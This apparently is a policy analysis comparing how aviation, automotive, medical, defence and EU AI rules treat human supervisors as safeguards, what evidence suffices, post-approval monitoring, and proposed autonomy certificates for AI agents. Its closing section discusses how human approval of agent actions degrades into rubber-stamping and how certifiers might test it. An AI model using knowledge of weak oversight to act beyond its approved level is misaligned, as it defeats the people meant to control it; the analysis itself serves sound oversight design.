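Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the people responsible for an AI system that advises an operator should identify other sources of the same information and where those sources come from. This provision is useful because, in the trials described earlier, a machine's reasons seemed to help people catch its mistakes when they had information the machine lacked. A requirement that covers only the display can't give them that information.

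In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Designers who follow them consider who needs information, why, what it should contain, and where, when and how to present it. These questions are useful for analysis, but the manufacturer still has to turn the answers into requirements.

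### Whether a supervisor counts as a safeguard

The regimes differ most on the role of the human. Some count a person's presence as a safeguard, while others call for the system to stay safe when the person does nothing.

The AI Act is closest to the first view. Article 14 requires every high-risk system to allow human oversight as a way to prevent or minimise risks. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output or stop the system, and the organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 acknowledges over-reliance, but awareness alone doesn't prevent it, and the article sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued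 that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human is there to take the blame.

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who simply followed the first would add no protection.

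EASA states that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Applicants need to give that person a clear and workable role, including training, alerts, override and recovery. EASA would give full credit for checking in one situation, where an organisation uses an AI tool in its work and somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. The organisation may then not need to qualify the tool. The drone supervisor could not meet that standard, because they have seconds to look at each route and rely on the component's own display.

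The UN driving rules are the clearest about what happens when the person fails. They separate features that need a "fallback user", someone in the car who takes over when asked, from features that don't. Features that need one must check that the user is ready before handing over. If the user doesn't respond, according to AUTOCRYPT, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. The user is therefore not the last protection against a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal to clarify that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their operational design domain.

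The rules seem less clear about a handover that comes too late. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed a set of changes. If there isn't enough time to hand over, the car should stop itself instead of passing control to an unprepared person. Otherwise it should:

- warn the user with a light and a sound or vibration, more strongly if they don't respond
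- suspend any entertainment that the car allows only while it is driving itself
- reduce its own control gradually, and increase it again if the user isn't driving safely
- check that the user is physically able to reach the controls and has responded appropriately

These proposals, which countries may not accept, would rule out handing over control with a warning like the one that sounded 0.2 seconds before the Tempe crash.

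The same UN forum treats driver assistance differently. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that help to steer and control the car, the driver remains responsible throughout. In January 2026, delegates endorsed an expansion of what such systems may do. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) called the technology risky. A driver with hands off the wheel may hardly notice whether the car is assisting or driving itself, but with assistance the driver's attention is the main safeguard. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns that people confuse the two and may pay too little attention as a result. It also argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving.

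People who help from a distance are harder to classify. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 references to remote roles in the draft regulation, which defines only one of them, remote termination. Britain has suggested four categories: switching features off, observing a fleet, giving the car information, and driving it. Existing EU rules for fully automated vehicles, as quoted by DGITM (2024), a French transport ministry directorate, allow a remote operator to help the vehicle, but the operator "shall not drive" it. The drone's supervisor would fit none of Britain's categories well, because a veto does more than give the drone information but doesn't amount to flying it. A company with such a supervisor should describe the supervisor's action and its time limit in the safety case, whatever the role is called.

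For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what. This division of work is defensible, since a commander with an hour to decide can exercise more judgment than an operator with two seconds. But it works only if the commander can predict what the weapon will do.

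The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it makes one exception for supervised systems. Some defensive systems are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attacks. There are good military reasons for this exemption, but the supervisor's ability to intervene is a weak one, because sudden attacks leave the least time to do so. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

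JSP 936 uses a different phrase, "meaningful human control", and lets the form of human involvement depend on the context. It also warns that more autonomy usually leaves less room for human decisions, and project teams have to take this into account. Neither country sets a numerical threshold for its phrase, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same weapon meets it.

American medical law goes furthest in relying on the human user. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Transparency and a doctor's review can therefore replace approval. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software for urgent decisions, because people rely more on automated advice when they don't have time to consider other information. That limit makes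 sense, but lack of time isn't the only obstacle to independent review. In the trial mentioned earlier, a model's wrong recommendations misled even doctors who had trained in using AI.

Where a machine can stop safely, the UN approach to fallback users seems the best of these because it benefits from an attentive person without depending on one. An aircraft in a storm can't just stop, so the drone company may still have to rely on its supervisor for some hazards. The company should then have to prove that the supervisor succeeds in handling them, a requirement that most of these rules only imply.

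### What evidence is enough

The UN driving rules rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and reports from the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that no single validation method is sufficient. Regulators expect a combination of simulation, track tests and real driving, and auditors examine how the company manages safety.

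This is a sensible response to a machine that nobody can test in every situation, but the rules set no numerical thresholds, so much depends on how strict the assessor is. A company could define a "competent and careful" driver as one its car already outperforms. Draft guidance would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard.

The draft guidance on testing with people says that test users should reflect those who will really use the system, not only engineers, and encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of numbers with calculations. But for tests of how users respond when they have to take over, the drafters removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a manufacturer tests 20 people and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That may be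 acceptable if the car stops itself whenever a user fails.

The guidance itself creates no obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it went to the UN forum's November 2026 session, with adoption planned for March 2027. The regulation also has gaps. Britain has found requirements with no matching provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirements. In the first case, assessors must enforce a requirement without an agreed way to check it.

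Authorities can also run their own tests. Under the draft guidance, these may take place inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. If a car collides with something during the maker's road tests, the maker would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before approval.

Medical regulators have more experience testing the person and the machine together. For software that helps doctors read scans, the FDA commonly looks at studies that compare doctors' performance with and without it. When no doctor interprets the result, the device has to perform well alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. In its trial, ordinary staff at primary care clinics took the pictures. The software had to exceed thresholds set in advance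 of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The drone company needs a similar trial, with ordinary users and pass marks set in advance.

The FDA's human factors guidance is less numerical and concentrates on critical tasks, those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. The maker watches representative users perform them, investigates each failure and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance also ranks design fixes above added warnings or training. The maker may well learn more from thoroughly investigating one missed alarm than from 59 successes, although a small trial can't show that failures are rare enough.

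For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a system works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Before fielding, officials must also be satisfied that the interface, doctrine and training let people exercise appropriate judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which is also when testing is most likely to be hurried.

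The UK Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, but offers no scale of dependability. The officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. For civilian products, project teams must identify what the ministry calls the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those of military use. If an army bought the cargo drone, it would have to test what happens when an enemy jams the drone's satellite navigation, because the company's evidence about storms and markets wouldn't cover that.

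Under the AI Act, most providers of systems used in areas such as hiring assess their own compliance. This keeps the burden low, but the people who wrote the argument also decide whether it is good enough, until something goes wrong or an authority asks to see it. The process doesn't require anyone outside the company to look for doubts the writers missed.

### What happens after approval

All five regimes now expect some attention to a system after approval. The UN rules require makers to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to authorities and use what they learn to revise the hazards listed in the safety case.

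Crash reports arrive too late to prevent the crashes they describe, so the European Commission has suggested indicators that might give earlier warning. It tested two on American driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The results are promising, but the records come from human drivers. Crashes are also so rare that most warnings would probably be false, as with the runtime monitors discussed earlier.

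For high-risk AI, the AI Act requires a monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, drifting data, cyber threats and misuse. It also suggests they ask what documents and audit access they need themselves. This second question matters because a regulator can require good monitoring and still depend on what the company chooses to send, as the Cruise case showed.

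The regimes also differ in how they treat updates. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a change to confirm that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. It also requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets undermine the original basis for approval. The AI Act lets makers have some changes assessed in advance, as does the FDA through its change control plans.

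For cars, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities approve how a company manages its AI, including how it handles data, validation and changes. GlobalAutoRegs notes that this would avoid both AI tests for each product and re-approval of updated models. Approval would be faster, but a good process can still produce a model that has become worse at dusk, and the authority would then learn of it from the company's monitoring or from a crash. If an update changed the mistakes people have learned to watch for, the drone company would need new trials with supervisors, not just an audit of its procedures.

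### Agents without a certifier

General-purpose AI agents use software tools to carry out tasks such as writing code, booking travel or handling email. No authority certifies them as aviation authorities certify aircraft, but some laws apply to particular uses. In the EU, for example, an agent will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems if it screens job applicants, but not if it arranges a holiday.

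Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed *autonomy certificates* in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define five levels by what the user does:

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks |
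| 4 | Approver | Steps in for blocked, risky or pre-specified actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and its surroundings. An independent body would issue it after testing how much human involvement the agent needs to reach a required standard. Suppose an agent completes 70% of a set of tasks correctly when the user is an observer, 85% when the user is an approver, and 96% when the user is a consultant, which is Level 3 (figures invented). If the standard is 95%, the agent would be certified to operate only up to Level 3. A company could use such certificates to decide what to let an agent do, and agents could check one another's certificates before working together.

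The proposal rightly treats autonomy as a design choice, so a capable agent can still be designed to ask before acting. It also measures performance with a person involved, which ordinary benchmarks leave out. In effect, it extends EASA's levels to software without a cockpit.

A high level of autonomy isn't the same as a high risk. An agent that sorts holiday photos unsupervised is less dangerous than one that moves money while a distracted person approves its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, also in 2025, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, how much they can affect their surroundings, the complexity of their goals, and how many kinds of task they can do. A certificate that rates autonomy with a single number would also need at least a list of permitted tools and tasks.

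A list of tool combinations soon becomes long, since an agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 of them. Tools that are harmless separately can also be risky together, such as access to private files and the ability to send email. Unless someone imposes one, a general-purpose agent has no limit comparable to the range of roads and weather stated for a driverless car. Certificates would also go out of date with each new model, and users don't keep to one level of autonomy. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

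The tests have the same weakness as other rules that credit a supervisor, because the approver in a test knows that someone is checking their work. Anthropic found in 2026 that people approved 93% of the coding agent's permission requests in ordinary use. Most requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a certifier would have to plant some bad requests to find out whether users catch them, as the drone company does with its routes. If real approvers clicked "yes" every time, an agent certified at Level 4 would in practice run at Level 5.

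*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues against building agents at the top of the scale, because risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It holds that some human control should always remain. A certificate for Level 5 might make such agents look acceptable. An issuer could refuse to grant that level, but a body paid by developers would be under pressure to grant it.

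Certificates look more workable for narrow jobs. If an agent only refunds purchases below $50, testers can count its errors and a simple guard can block anything larger. A certification body could reasonably certify the agent at Level 5 for that job. The body would also need the power to inspect the agent in use and suspend its certificate, as California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. No body currently has that power over agents in general.
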